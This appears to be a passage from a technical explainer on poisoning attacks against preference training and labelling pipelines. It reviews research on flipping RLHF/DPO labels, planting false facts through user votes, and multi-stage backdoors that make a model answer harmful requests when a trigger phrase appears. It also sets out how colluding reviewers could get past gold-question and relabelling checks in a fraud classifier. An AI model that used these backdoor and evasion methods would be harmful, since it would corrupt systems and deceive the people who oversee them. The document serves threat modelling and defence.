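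Both studies let the attacker pick from the whole dataset, which fits an intruder in the label store better than one corrupt rater. Flipping 0.5% of Shi and colleagues' labels means changing the labels on about 510 particular pairs. If pairs are assigned at random, a rater who supplies 1% of the labels would see about five of those pairs.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a lower limit on the number of flips. Their result covers DPO on a fixed dataset with a log-linear model, in which the log-odds between two answers are a weighted sum of fixed features. The argument runs as follows:

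1. Each label pushes the model's parameters towards the preferred answer. The push weakens as the model comes to agree with the label.
2. The opposite label pushes the other way. The strengths of the two pushes always add up to the same amount.
3. Flipping a label therefore shifts the total push by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. With features of length at most one, the shift is at most 2β, where β plays the same role in DPO as τ above.
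4. At the attacker's target, the original training objective pushes the model away with some total force G. The attacker has to cancel that force, which takes at least G/(2β) flips.

If G is 50 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 250 flips. The true number may be much higher, and some targets are impossible to reach because no combination of the available pairs pushes in the right direction. Deciding whether a suitable combination exists is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works.

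The company can't use this limit as a guarantee for its assistant because modern language models are not log-linear. Yang and colleagues show that in other models the effect of a flip generally depends on the current parameters.

### A contributor who also writes the comparisons

Some developers accept whole comparisons from outside, including the prompt and both outputs. Kusaka and colleagues place a 2024 attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues in this setting because it inserted complete comparisons, which changed how favourably a language model wrote about chosen subjects. RLHFPoison, also from 2024, only flipped the choices in existing comparisons. Both attacks showed early on that poisoned preferences can steer a language model, but they assumed different attackers.

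The most detailed recent survey of how developers get their preference data covers image models. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025, since revised), Duan, Yao and colleagues examined 14 models released from mid-2023 onwards. They couldn't tell whether four used RLHF. For the other ten, developers reported no RLHF in the five released up to May 2025 and reported using it in all five released since August 2025.

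Duan and colleagues then followed preference data through five stages:

- Developers obtain large amounts of it from crowds, including the dataset used in the attack.
- Labelling platforms check workers against known answers and keep a trust score for each one.
- Some developers replace human raters with a model that judges images.
- Developers build reward models partly on openly available components, which an attacker can study.
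- Filters remove pairs with too small a difference in preference, poor text or too little variety.

The survey shows that crowds supply such data, but not that an attacker could join one. Duan and colleagues call access to the workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact". Anyone who uses their success rates as a forecast for a commercial product should repeat that premise.

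They tested two versions of the contributor. One controls both the images and the labels, and doesn't need to know how the models work. The other knows which image encoder the training process uses but submits only images and prompts, and honest annotators choose the labels. In the second version, the better-looking image in each pair carries faint changes that make the encoder represent it as containing something else. Annotators preferred that image in 92% of 120 test pairs. These annotators would pass known-answer checks because they answer honestly.

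Duan and colleagues applied the second version to two image models, using two training methods and six goals, such as making pictures of chief executives come out bald. The attacker supplied 2% of the preference pairs, roughly 900. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the attacker's chosen content appeared in 41% to 97% of the relevant images, compared with 2% to 27% before the attack. Both failures involved anime-style cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which had produced none in 256 attempts before the attack. Duan and colleagues think these attacks failed because reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model sometimes produces.

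### A user whose ratings go back into training

An ordinary user of the assistant writes prompts and rates the replies, but the model writes the replies. The user can still ask questions that sometimes draw out a false answer and upvote it when it appears. This attacker needs only an account and has a role between those of an annotator and a contributor.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, list three reasons why developers have treated user ratings as low-risk. Honest users should outnumber a dishonest one, preference training supposedly changes a model's style more than its knowledge, and users can't write the training examples themselves. They tested these assumptions on models with about seven billion parameters, using simulated feedback logs.

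The first experiment tested whether preference training could implant false facts at all, by giving the attacker direct access to the training data. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned. The trained model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%. These results show that preference training can change what a model states as fact, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would succeed.

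Hillel and colleagues report that the attack also works through prompts and votes alone, with hundreds of interactions. It introduced invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits under both training methods they tried.

Researchers disagree about whether honest users would dilute the attack on a large service. If the 200 examples were among a million ratings, they would make up 0.02% of the data instead of 10%. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds comparisons to a preference dataset must add them in proportion to the dataset's size.

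The two results may both hold, because they concern different kinds of attack. Which one applies may depend on whether honest data contradict the lie. Nobody else rates answers about an imaginary animal, so 200 examples may be enough however large the dataset grows. Customers ask about disputes every day, so honest votes count against a false answer. A false claim about one small merchant is closer to the imaginary animal, because few honest votes are likely to contradict it.

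The company would also know little about the people who vote. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently, and proposes a way to estimate how attentive each user is. This addresses carelessness, but an attacker who carefully compares answers and always votes for the false ones could look attentive.

### Attackers at different stages of training

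Developers usually train a language model on written example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it on preferences. Different people often supply the data for each stage. Duddu and colleagues' scheme for colluding attackers did not cover two attackers who both act during training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies that case.

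Sanderson and colleagues consider an attacker who wants a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. During fine-tuning, the attacker adds the phrase to some harmful requests and replaces the model's refusals with harmful answers. During preference training, the attacker adds the phrase to some prompts and swaps the preferred and rejected answers. Sanderson and colleagues call this swap label flipping, but an annotator who can't edit prompts couldn't carry out the attack.

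When 2% of the refusal examples were poisoned, fine-tuning alone produced a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. Preference training on honest labels then reduced its success to nearly zero, which would reassure a company that tested only the finished model. The next table shows the results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, when the second stage used DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Harmful answers when the phrase appears |
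|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the misleading result of testing each attacker separately. The term fits the fine-tuning attacker well but the preference attacker less so, since here the preference attacker nearly succeeded alone with 1.5% of the pairs.

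Sanderson and colleagues also compare poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs with poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs, as if both attacks used the same budget, but the 0.5% and the 1% are shares of different totals. There were 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% of them is about 23. If there were 40,000 preference pairs, poisoning 1.5% of them would take 600 pairs, while the split attack would take 400 pairs and about 23 written examples.

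RLHF gave stronger evidence for the illusion. Poisoning up to 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect alone, and the same was true of poisoned fine-tuning followed by honest preferences. Together they produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in Qwen3 1.7B. The failure with anime cats suggests that fine-tuning makes the model give harmful answers some of the time, and the corrupted reward model then prevents RLHF from removing them.

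The order of the training stages also matters. An unpoisoned round of DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model largely removed the backdoor before the reward model could revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO survived the later stage.

The attackers don't have to know about each other. Sanderson and colleagues gave two attackers separate phrases and poisoned 1% of the data at each stage. After DPO, both phrases made the model's answers more harmful, and the later attacker's phrase had a much larger effect. After RLHF with 3% of the reward model's pairs poisoned, the effects were negligible.

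The company should therefore list who supplies data to each training stage, even if separate teams manage the stages. It should also note who can supply more than one stage, because a labelling firm that writes example answers and rates new ones could mount both attacks.

### Why the headline percentages can't be compared

The studies use "percent poisoned" for different quantities, and they measure different kinds of success.

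| Study | What the attacker controls | What the percentage measures | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusaka and colleagues | Choices on any pairs | 5% of preference labels, before savings | Longer answers |
| Shi and colleagues | Choices on pairs picked with the help of a reward model | 0.5% to 5% of preference labels | A lower safety score for the reward model |
| Duan and colleagues | Prompts and images, with or without the labels | 2% of preference pairs | Chosen content in the finished model's images |
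| Hillel and colleagues, direct access | Complete training examples | 10% of 2,000 examples | False statements |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Prompts and choices; answers too during fine-tuning | A share of refusal examples or of preference pairs | Harmful answers when a phrase appears |

One percent of Sanderson and colleagues' refusal examples is 45 examples, or under 0.2% of all their fine-tuning data. One percent of Shi and colleagues' labels is about 1,000. We can't tell from these counts which attack would take more effort, since writing a harmful answer is more work than clicking on one.

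The company's threat model should state how many labels an adversary can flip and who chooses them. If the adversary can flip 0.5% of the company's 50,000 labels, that is 250 flips. As with fraud labels, these flips do more damage if an intruder chooses them than if they fall on pairs randomly assigned to one rater.

### When a rule replaces the rater

Developers can train on some tasks without preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues describe group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. Training makes answers that score above average more likely. They argue that this method is essentially immune to preference poisoning when a fixed rule provides the scores, because it then uses no outside preference labels.

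The protection comes from the rule, not from GRPO. Duan and colleagues used a version of GRPO with a reward model trained on poisoned preferences, and the attack worked for five of the six goals on Stable Diffusion 3.5. So if a company reports only that it "uses GRPO", readers can't tell whether labels can corrupt its training.

Even when a fixed rule scores the answers, someone has to supply the information it relies on. Suppose the company trains its assistant to calculate refunds, and a program gives an answer one point if the amount matches an answer key. Several people could corrupt the scores.

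| What someone changes | Who could do it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| An entry in the answer key | Whoever supplies or stores the answers | One question |
| The program that compares answers | An engineer, or the author of a library it uses | Potentially every question |
| The set of questions | Whoever chooses the training tasks | Whole topics that the assistant never practises |

An entry in the answer key is a label, so the earlier analysis of label tampering still applies to it. A false entry may have no effect if the model never gives the false answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, so if one of four answers earns a point, that answer gets +1.7 and the others get −0.6. When the entry is false, correct answers earn nothing, so if none of the four answers matches the entry, all the scores are zero and the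 model learns nothing from the question. If one answer does match, training reinforces it.

Changing the program is more dangerous. Suppose an engineer makes the program accept "no refund due" whenever the merchant's record is incomplete. The model probably gives that answer occasionally, so training can make it more likely on every such question, even if no preference label is false.

Sanderson and colleagues assume that the company controls the whole training process and trusts its computing provider. They cite Blagoev and colleagues, who poisoned GRPO training when untrusted computers generated some of the answers. Their claim therefore rules out only one route of attack in a trusted system, and the rest of the threat model must cover the others.

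Rules also cover only part of an assistant's job. A program can check an amount but not whether a reply is clear or considerate. If the company uses another language model to judge those qualities, that model is an oracle and needs its own entry in the threat model. If it uses people, it is relying on preference labels again.

### When honest raters disagree

Honest people prefer different answers, so a rater who often disagrees with the majority may be an honest member of a group with different tastes. *ComPO* (2024) used votes in Reddit communities as a stand-in for their members' preferences and trained a model to take the community into account. When the model wrote for the wrong community, its answers were worse for the intended readers.

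A filter based on agreement can remove honest raters with minority tastes and keep an attacker. Suppose 80 of the company's 100 raters choose the more detailed reply in 80% of comparisons, and the other 20 choose the shorter one in 80%. The majority almost always favours the detailed reply, so raters in the larger group agree with the majority 80% of the time and those in the smaller group 20% of the time. A corrupt rater who shares the larger group's tastes but votes against the majority on disputes, which make up 4% of the comparisons, still agrees with it 77% of the time. If the company dismisses everyone below 50%, it loses the 20 honest raters in the smaller group and keeps the corrupt one.

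*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) separates deliberate flips from random noise, such as annotation errors and the effects of using too few experts. It proposes versions of DPO that withstand a set number of flips, including adversarial ones. With a limit on the number of flips, the company doesn't need to know anyone's motive. But a shared preference for short replies is neither noise nor an attack, and it can change the model as much as an attack would. The company has to decide whether it wants that change.

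The company could start by marking which comparisons involve a fact it can check. If one reply gives the right deadline for a dispute and the other gives the wrong one, a rater who picks the wrong one as more accurate is mistaken or lying, whatever their taste. If both replies are accurate and one is shorter, disagreement alone doesn't show whether a rater is honest.

An attacker can exploit comparisons of the second kind too. A corrupt rater could consistently prefer short replies about one merchant's charges because those replies leave out the right to dispute a charge. Each vote would look like a matter of taste. But a rater who honestly likes short replies should prefer them on other subjects too. A preference that appears only where that merchant gains is therefore a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that anyone paid for it.

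## Choosing checks and testing the threat model

The payments company assumes that at least 16 of its 20 reviewers are honest. It can't observe honesty directly, so it needs checks whose results would differ if the assumption were false. Each check has assumptions of its own, and an attacker who knows them can often get past it.

| Check | What it assumes | How it fails | What the company sees when it fails |
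|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Reviewers can't recognise them, and they include the kind of fraud under attack | A reviewer recognises them, or lies only about a kind they leave out | Good gold scores while refund losses rise |
| Relabelling by others | The second labeller is honest and doesn't share the first one's mistakes | A colluder confirms a lie or disputes a true label | Few disagreements, or many disputed refunds that never reach the training set |
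| Reliability scores | A reviewer is equally reliable on every kind of transaction | A colluder earns a good record on ordinary transactions | Colluders among the best-rated reviewers |
| Secured test set | Its labels are true, the attacker can't see it, and it holds enough examples of the fraud under attack | It holds too few false refunds to affect the total | Steady overall accuracy |
| Random queries mixed with chosen ones | Honest reviewers answer them, and the fraud is common enough to turn up | Random picks miss a rare kind of fraud | No false refunds in the random sample |
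| Training with a guarantee | The number of false labels stays below a stated limit | Lies build up over many weeks | A certificate for a limit that the attacker has already passed |

Most of these failures look like improvements, so the company needs at least one figure from outside the labelling process, such as the losses that the finance team traces to refunds the classifier let through.

### How many gold questions it takes

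Suppose reviewer 14 takes money to pass false refunds but lies about only half of those that arrive. False refunds make up 4% of the queries, so 2% of the reviewer's answers are lies. If the company draws its gold questions at random from similar transactions, the chance that n questions catch at least one lie is

1 − 0.98^n

This chance is 33% for 20 questions and 95% for 149, about three weeks' work for someone who labels 50 transactions a week. If the gold set contains no false refunds, reviewer 14 can answer every question truthfully, so the chance is zero however many questions the company asks.

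The calculation also leaves out honest mistakes. An honest reviewer who errs on 10% of transactions has an 88% chance of failing at least one of 20 gold questions. Reviewer 14, who makes the same mistakes and also lies, has a 92% chance, so one failure is almost no evidence of dishonesty. The company would have to distinguish an error rate of 11.8% from one of 10%. To catch 95% of such liars while wrongly flagging 5% of honest reviewers, it would need about 3,200 gold questions per reviewer, which is more than a year's work.

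It does much better if every gold question is a false refund. The honest reviewer then gets 10% of them wrong and reviewer 14 gets 55% wrong. Suppose the company asks each reviewer ten of these questions and flags anyone who gets four or more wrong. It would catch reviewer 14 90% of the time and flag an honest reviewer 1.3% of the time. Among 20 honest reviewers, there is still a 23% chance of flagging at least one, so a flag should lead to an investigation before any dismissal.

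For preference labels, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using questions with highly certain answers as gold questions. Honest raters seldom fail these, so each failure is more informative. But the gold set leaves out the questions that divide honest raters, where an attacker needs to flip the fewest labels to change the result. A corrupt rater could therefore answer every gold question correctly and still change the result on close questions.

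### When reviewers recognise the gold

The company's known false refunds usually come from settled cases, so they involve merchants it has already caught. A fraud ring can tell reviewer 14 which merchants it is using now. If the reviewer lies only about those, even a gold set made entirely of known false refunds will detect none of the lies.

Workers can also recognise gold questions by their repetition. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag questions that recur from a small gold pool. In the fraud system, each live transaction goes to one reviewer, so a transaction that two reviewers have seen is probably a check. Suppose the company has 200 gold questions and each of four colluders has answered a random half of them. When one colluder gets a gold question they haven't answered before, there is an 88% chance that at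 least one of the others has seen it.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, automated this comparison with a browser plug-in and a server through which workers share information. The system infers which parts of a job are likely to be gold. It still works against various forms of randomisation and against programmatic gold, which software generates by, for example, altering items whose answers the company knows. In tests on data from a real crowdsourcing platform, workers who used the system spent more time on the questions it flagged but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. The study shows that workers can recognise gold. These workers had no reason to sabotage the rest of the job, but a bribed reviewer could use the same flags to decide which questions to answer truthfully.

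To make gold questions harder to recognise by their repetition, the company can retire them after a few uses and send some live transactions to several reviewers. It can also have an expert check a selection of the reviewers' answers, an option that *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* mentions. Reviewers can't tell which transactions will be checked this way, because the company chooses them only after the reviewers have answered.

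### Relabelling live transactions

Suppose four colluders lie about every false refund they receive, which is about eight of the week's 40. The in-house expert can relabel 100 transactions a week. If the expert draws them at random from all 1,000, the chance of finding at least one of the eight lies is 57%. If reviewers passed 150 refunds that week and the expert checks 50 of those at random, the chance is 96%. This leaves 50 checks for a random sample of everything else.

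Honest reviewers also pass some bad refunds, so one wrongly passed refund doesn't identify a colluder. But if the company adds up the expert's findings by reviewer over ten weeks, it would see an average of about seven wrongly passed refunds from each colluder and fewer than one from each honest reviewer.

Any reliability score based on these results should be calculated separately for each kind of transaction, because a colluder who lies only about false refunds can score higher overall than an honest reviewer.

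### What a secured test set can detect

Before releasing a new model, the company runs it on a secured test set of transactions with trusted labels. Reviewers never see this set, and the company never trains on it. Vassilev and colleagues say attacks that degrade a whole model usually show up in standard measures such as accuracy, but they call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. They cite an impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues for attacks on a subpopulation, which is a group of similar cases such as refunds from new merchants. These attacks require little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the group, which may be small. Zhao and colleagues add that deep neural networks can memorise poisoned examples without losing much accuracy on the rest.

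If the company's pool of 100,000 transactions contains 100 false refunds, a random test set of 2,000 will contain about two. Missing every false refund would lower a model's accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. The company therefore needs a separate test set of, say, 200 known false refunds. If a model normally catches 80% of them, the standard error on this set is about three percentage points, so a fall to 60% would be easy to detect.

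Comparing each model only with the previous week's can miss a slow attack. If the alarm sounds at a drop of two points, an attacker who lowers the model's score by 1.5 points a week can remove 15 points in ten weeks without triggering it. The company should also compare each model with a fixed model from before the period. It also has to keep adding recent frauds to the test set, and the expert has to label them, because a reviewer who labels test cases can hide the damage.

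Another gap appears when uncertainty sampling stops selecting some kinds of refund. Choosing some queries at random and reserving others for suspected refunds brings those kinds back.

### One malicious labeller in eleven

*Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) proposes a method that combines a secured test set with relabelling. The task was to tell aeroplanes from frogs in small photographs. Ten labellers made honest mistakes 5% of the time, and an eleventh deliberately labelled aeroplanes as frogs. The baseline learner chose images at random and had no defence. Its accuracy stayed between 44% and 52%, even with labels for all 3,000 training images. The proposed method used about a third of the images and reached 89%, the same accuracy as a model trained on the full set without an attack.

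The baseline's fall to the level of guessing is hard to explain. If the eleven labellers shared the images evenly, the malicious one would have mislabelled 9% of the aeroplanes. With honest mistakes added, about 14% of aeroplane labels and 5% of frog labels would be wrong, or roughly 9% of all labels. The limit of 2η described earlier would keep the error below 20%, apart from sampling error. That limit applies to a random sample, which the baseline used, and to a learner that finds the rule with the fewest training errors. A neural network may not find that rule, but the fall is still much larger than expected from these numbers.

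The malicious labeller would have had to label about 47% of the aeroplanes to make right and wrong labels equally common among them. Lin and colleagues don't say how they divided the queries among the labellers, so a reader can't tell whether this happened. Even if it did, it would not explain the lowest accuracy, 44%, because a model that always answers "frog" scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers of both classes. Unstable training or a programming error might explain it.

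It is also unclear how much the label checks contributed to the 89%. Unlike the baseline, the proposed method chose more varied images and trained on artificially altered copies of them. Even without a malicious labeller, the proposed method needed an average of 572 labels to reach 89%, while the baseline needed 1,186. A fairer test would have added only the label checks to the baseline.

The checks work as follows:

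1. Retrain the model and compare its accuracy on the secured test set with the previous model's.
2. If accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, have three other labellers relabel the new images.
3. Discard any image on which the labels disagree.
4. If the three agree with each other but not with the original labeller, reduce the trust placed in that labeller.

Lin and colleagues chose three relabellers because people classify such images correctly 93.9% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three is right is more than 99.95%. But the rule discards an image unless all three agree, and all three are right only 83% of the time. The rule also depends on honest relabellers, since a single liar can block the correct label for an aeroplane by calling it a frog.

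Suppose the company draws each panel of three at random from the 20 reviewers in the fraud pool, four of whom collude, and honest reviewers err 10% of the time. Only about 14 of the week's 40 false refunds would keep the correct label, and about 25 would drop out of the training data because the panel disagreed. The attacker would remove most of the evidence about this kind of fraud without getting many false labels accepted. The company should send disputed refunds to the expert instead of discarding them.

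The attack in the test was also easy to notice because it affected half of the classes. An attack on 4% of transactions might never lower accuracy enough to trigger the relabelling.

### Guarantees against a stated number of flips

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction or push the error above a given bound. Vassilev and colleagues list several, including one by Rosenfeld and colleagues that adds random noise during training to protect against flipped labels. Another, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions.

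Splitting the data among models that vote can guarantee that a prediction will not change if a limited number of labels are flipped. Suppose 50 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, judge a refund, and 38 vote "fraud" and 12 vote "legitimate". Each label belongs to only one part, so one flip can change at most one vote. Twelve flips would leave a majority of at least 26 to 24, but a thirteenth could produce a tie, so the prediction is certified against up to 12 flips.

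The limit of twelve false labels applies to the whole training set, so a reviewer who gives two a week exceeds it in the seventh week. The certificate also covers only whether the prediction could change, so a model's wrong decision to approve a refund can still be certified.

The proof assumes that a false label in one part leaves the other 49 parts unchanged. Active learning can break this assumption, because a false label can change the model, which changes the next queries and so the data in every part. To keep the guarantee, each model would have to choose its own queries and learn only from the answers to them.

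The company could instead create one part per reviewer. Twenty models would vote, and a corrupt reviewer could control only one vote, however many labels they falsified. A majority of 15 to 5 would withstand four corrupt reviewers, who could only reduce it to 11 to 9. This fits the company's assumption about collusion, but each model would get only 50 labels a week, including about two false refunds. Many of the votes on refunds would probably be too close to certify.

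### Attackers who adapt during training

According to *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025), earlier certificates cover attackers who prepare their false data before training begins. The paper's method covers an attacker who watches the model after every update before choosing the next false example. Each example has a fixed probability ε of coming from the attacker.

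The method gives every possible state of the model a score, λ. For each state and each possible attack, it adds the attacker's immediate gain to the expected change in the score. The largest of these totals is an upper bound on the attacker's long-run average gain, because rises and falls in the score cancel out over time, leaving only the gains.

Suppose a program estimates the normal refund amount by keeping 90% of its old estimate and adding 10% of each new value. Honest values equal the true amount. The attacker supplies 5% of the values, and a filter rejects any value more than $100 from the true amount.

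1. If the estimate is off by x dollars, the expected error after the next value is at most 0.9x + 0.5. The 0.5 is 10% of $100, 5% of the time.
2. Let the score be λ = 10x. Its expected change is at most 10(0.9x + 0.5) − 10x, or 5 − x.
3. The attacker's gain is the current error, x. Adding it gives 5, whatever x is.

The average error can't exceed $5, however the attacker adapts. An attacker who always submits a value $100 too high causes an average error of exactly $5, so the bound can't be lowered.

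Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for averages and for linear classifiers, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They tested the classifiers on images and also trained a linear model to score chatbot answers for helpfulness and correctness. In the image tests, three kinds of simulated attack, including label flipping, always did less damage than the certified maximum, so the worst possible attack would do an amount of damage somewhere between the simulated results and that maximum. Poor choices of learning rate and regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model's weights small) made the model much more vulnerable.

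The certificates for classifiers bound the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified example. A certificate of 0.3 means that at most 30% of examples are wrong on average, while a certificate of 1 or more gives no useful limit on mistakes. The company would also have to calculate a certificate for false refunds alone. The method allows a narrower target like this, but in the image tests the attacker's goal was to raise the average loss on all the data.

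The result does not cover the fraud loop because it assumes that honest examples come from a fixed distribution, whereas an active learner changes which transactions it requests. It also assumes that the attacker gets to supply only a random subset of the examples, which excludes an intruder who picks stored answers to edit. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the checks

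The malicious labeller in Lin and colleagues' experiment followed a fixed rule and did nothing to avoid the relabelling. A bribed reviewer would have a reason to. The company can rehearse such an attack on a copy of the system, using past transactions whose true labels it has since established:

1. Tell the person playing the attacker how the company selects queries, combines answers, chooses gold questions and sets its alarms. Withhold only the random choices made each week.
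2. Give the attacker four reviewer accounts, 200 answers a week and a group of merchants whose false refunds should pass.
3. Run ten weekly rounds with retraining. Between rounds, show the attacker whatever a reviewer or merchant would see and allow a change of tactics.
4. Record how many false refunds the final model passes, when the checks raised an alarm and how many honest reviewers they flagged.
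5. Repeat the test without an attacker to measure false alarms.
6. After changing a check, let the attacker plan again from the beginning.

The last step matters because replaying the old attack tests only whether the company has blocked that attack.

An attacker who knows about the expert's checks might have each colluder lie once every four weeks. In ten weeks, the expert would find one or two wrongly passed refunds from each colluder, which could easily be honest mistakes. But the four colluders would tell about one lie a week between them instead of eight. The check would limit the damage without identifying anyone, so a test that counted only detected liars would record a failure.

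A rehearsal can find a weakness but can't prove that none exist. The person playing the attacker may miss something that a fraud ring with months to experiment would find.

### Ranking the risks

The company can't rehearse every attack at once. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, propose a way to rank attacks on a machine-learning system from 0 to 10. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. Separate questions ask how easily that attacker could alter the training data, the labels and the model's parameters. The score combines three figures:

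- Feasibility, which multiplies together the answers for everything the attack requires and then rescales the result.
- Success rate, which comes from published attacks and gives more weight to those on similar systems.
- Impact, which depends on how many kinds of harm the attack causes and how serious they are.

Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six real systems, including one that ranks product reviews. Three experts gave the method's rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. They saw the rankings before scoring them, which may have encouraged agreement, and the evaluation relied on opinions instead of testing the attacks. The experts also suggested asking how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring may catch an attacker who sends many.

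The table applies a simplified version to the fraud system, multiplying the three figures together and then by ten. The inputs are illustrative guesses, which the company would replace with its own.

| Threat | Feasibility | Success rate | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits stored answers | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| A merchant submits harmless refunds to prepare for false ones | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
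| Four reviewers collude | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| An engineer sends refunds to a corrupt reviewer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| One corrupt reviewer acts alone | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The ranking depends heavily on the guesses. Halving the intruder's feasibility to 0.1 moves that threat from joint first to joint third. The company should use the ranking to decide what to test first, but shouldn't ignore a threat because it ranks low. Published success rates can mislead too. Lin and colleagues' baseline would count as a nearly complete success for one labeller in eleven, although nobody can tell how many labels that person supplied.

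Multiplication also gives an attack a total score of zero if any of its requirements scores zero. If the company enters zero because it assumes that nobody can edit stored answers, every attack that requires editing them will rank last, and the ranking will never prompt anyone to test that assumption. Anything the threat model assumes to be safe should have a small score above zero.

### The completed threat model

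The company can now write its threat model on one page. Where it has no evidence for an assumption, the entry says so.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | A classifier that selects 1,000 transactions a week for 20 reviewers, takes one answer for each and retrains from scratch |
| Attacker's goal | To pass false refunds from new merchants without a visible fall in overall accuracy |
| Capabilities and budget | Up to four colluding reviewers, with 200 answers a week, about eight of them on false refunds. A merchant can also submit any transactions but supply at most 20 of the week's queries |
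| Knowledge | All rules, checks and alarm levels, but not the week's random choices |
| Required result | After ten weeks of attack, the model still catches at least 70% of the false refunds in the secured test set, compared with 80% normally |
| Not covered | A manager at the labelling firm who controls all 20 accounts |

| Assumption | Evidence | Check | What forces a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
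| The 20 accounts belong to 20 people who work in the firm's office | Staff records and personal security keys | Two unannounced visits a year | Home working, a subcontractor or a person who doesn't match an account |
| At most four reviewers collude | Background checks, but none for the number four | The expert relabels 50 passed refunds a week and the company totals the errors by reviewer | Five reviewers with four or more wrongly passed refunds each in ten weeks |
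| Honest reviewers err independently on about 10% of transactions | A trial in which all 20 and the expert label the same queries | Repeat the trial every three months | An error rate above 15%, or many reviewers wrong on the same transactions |
| Reviewers give their own answers | Locked-down computers | Search for groups of reviewers who make the same unusual mistakes | Suggested answers on the review screen, or a tool the company didn't approve |
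| Reviewers can't influence which transactions they get | Code and logs of the assignment program | Compare each reviewer's share of refunds with the expected 5% every week | Any change to the program, or a share far above 5% |
| Nobody alters answers after delivery | Access records for the label store | Compare stored answers with the firm's signed copy every week | Any difference between the two |
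| No merchant can get round the limit of 20 queries | Identity checks on merchants | Search for merchants that share owners or bank accounts | Linked accounts that together exceed the limit |
| The expert is honest and nearly always right | Past accuracy, but none about bribery | A second expert repeats ten checks a week, and finance reports later losses | Losses on refunds that the expert approved |
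| The secured test set is secret and includes current kinds of fraud | Separate storage and labels from the expert | Add newly traced false refunds every month | A leak, or a kind of fraud that appears in losses but not in the set |
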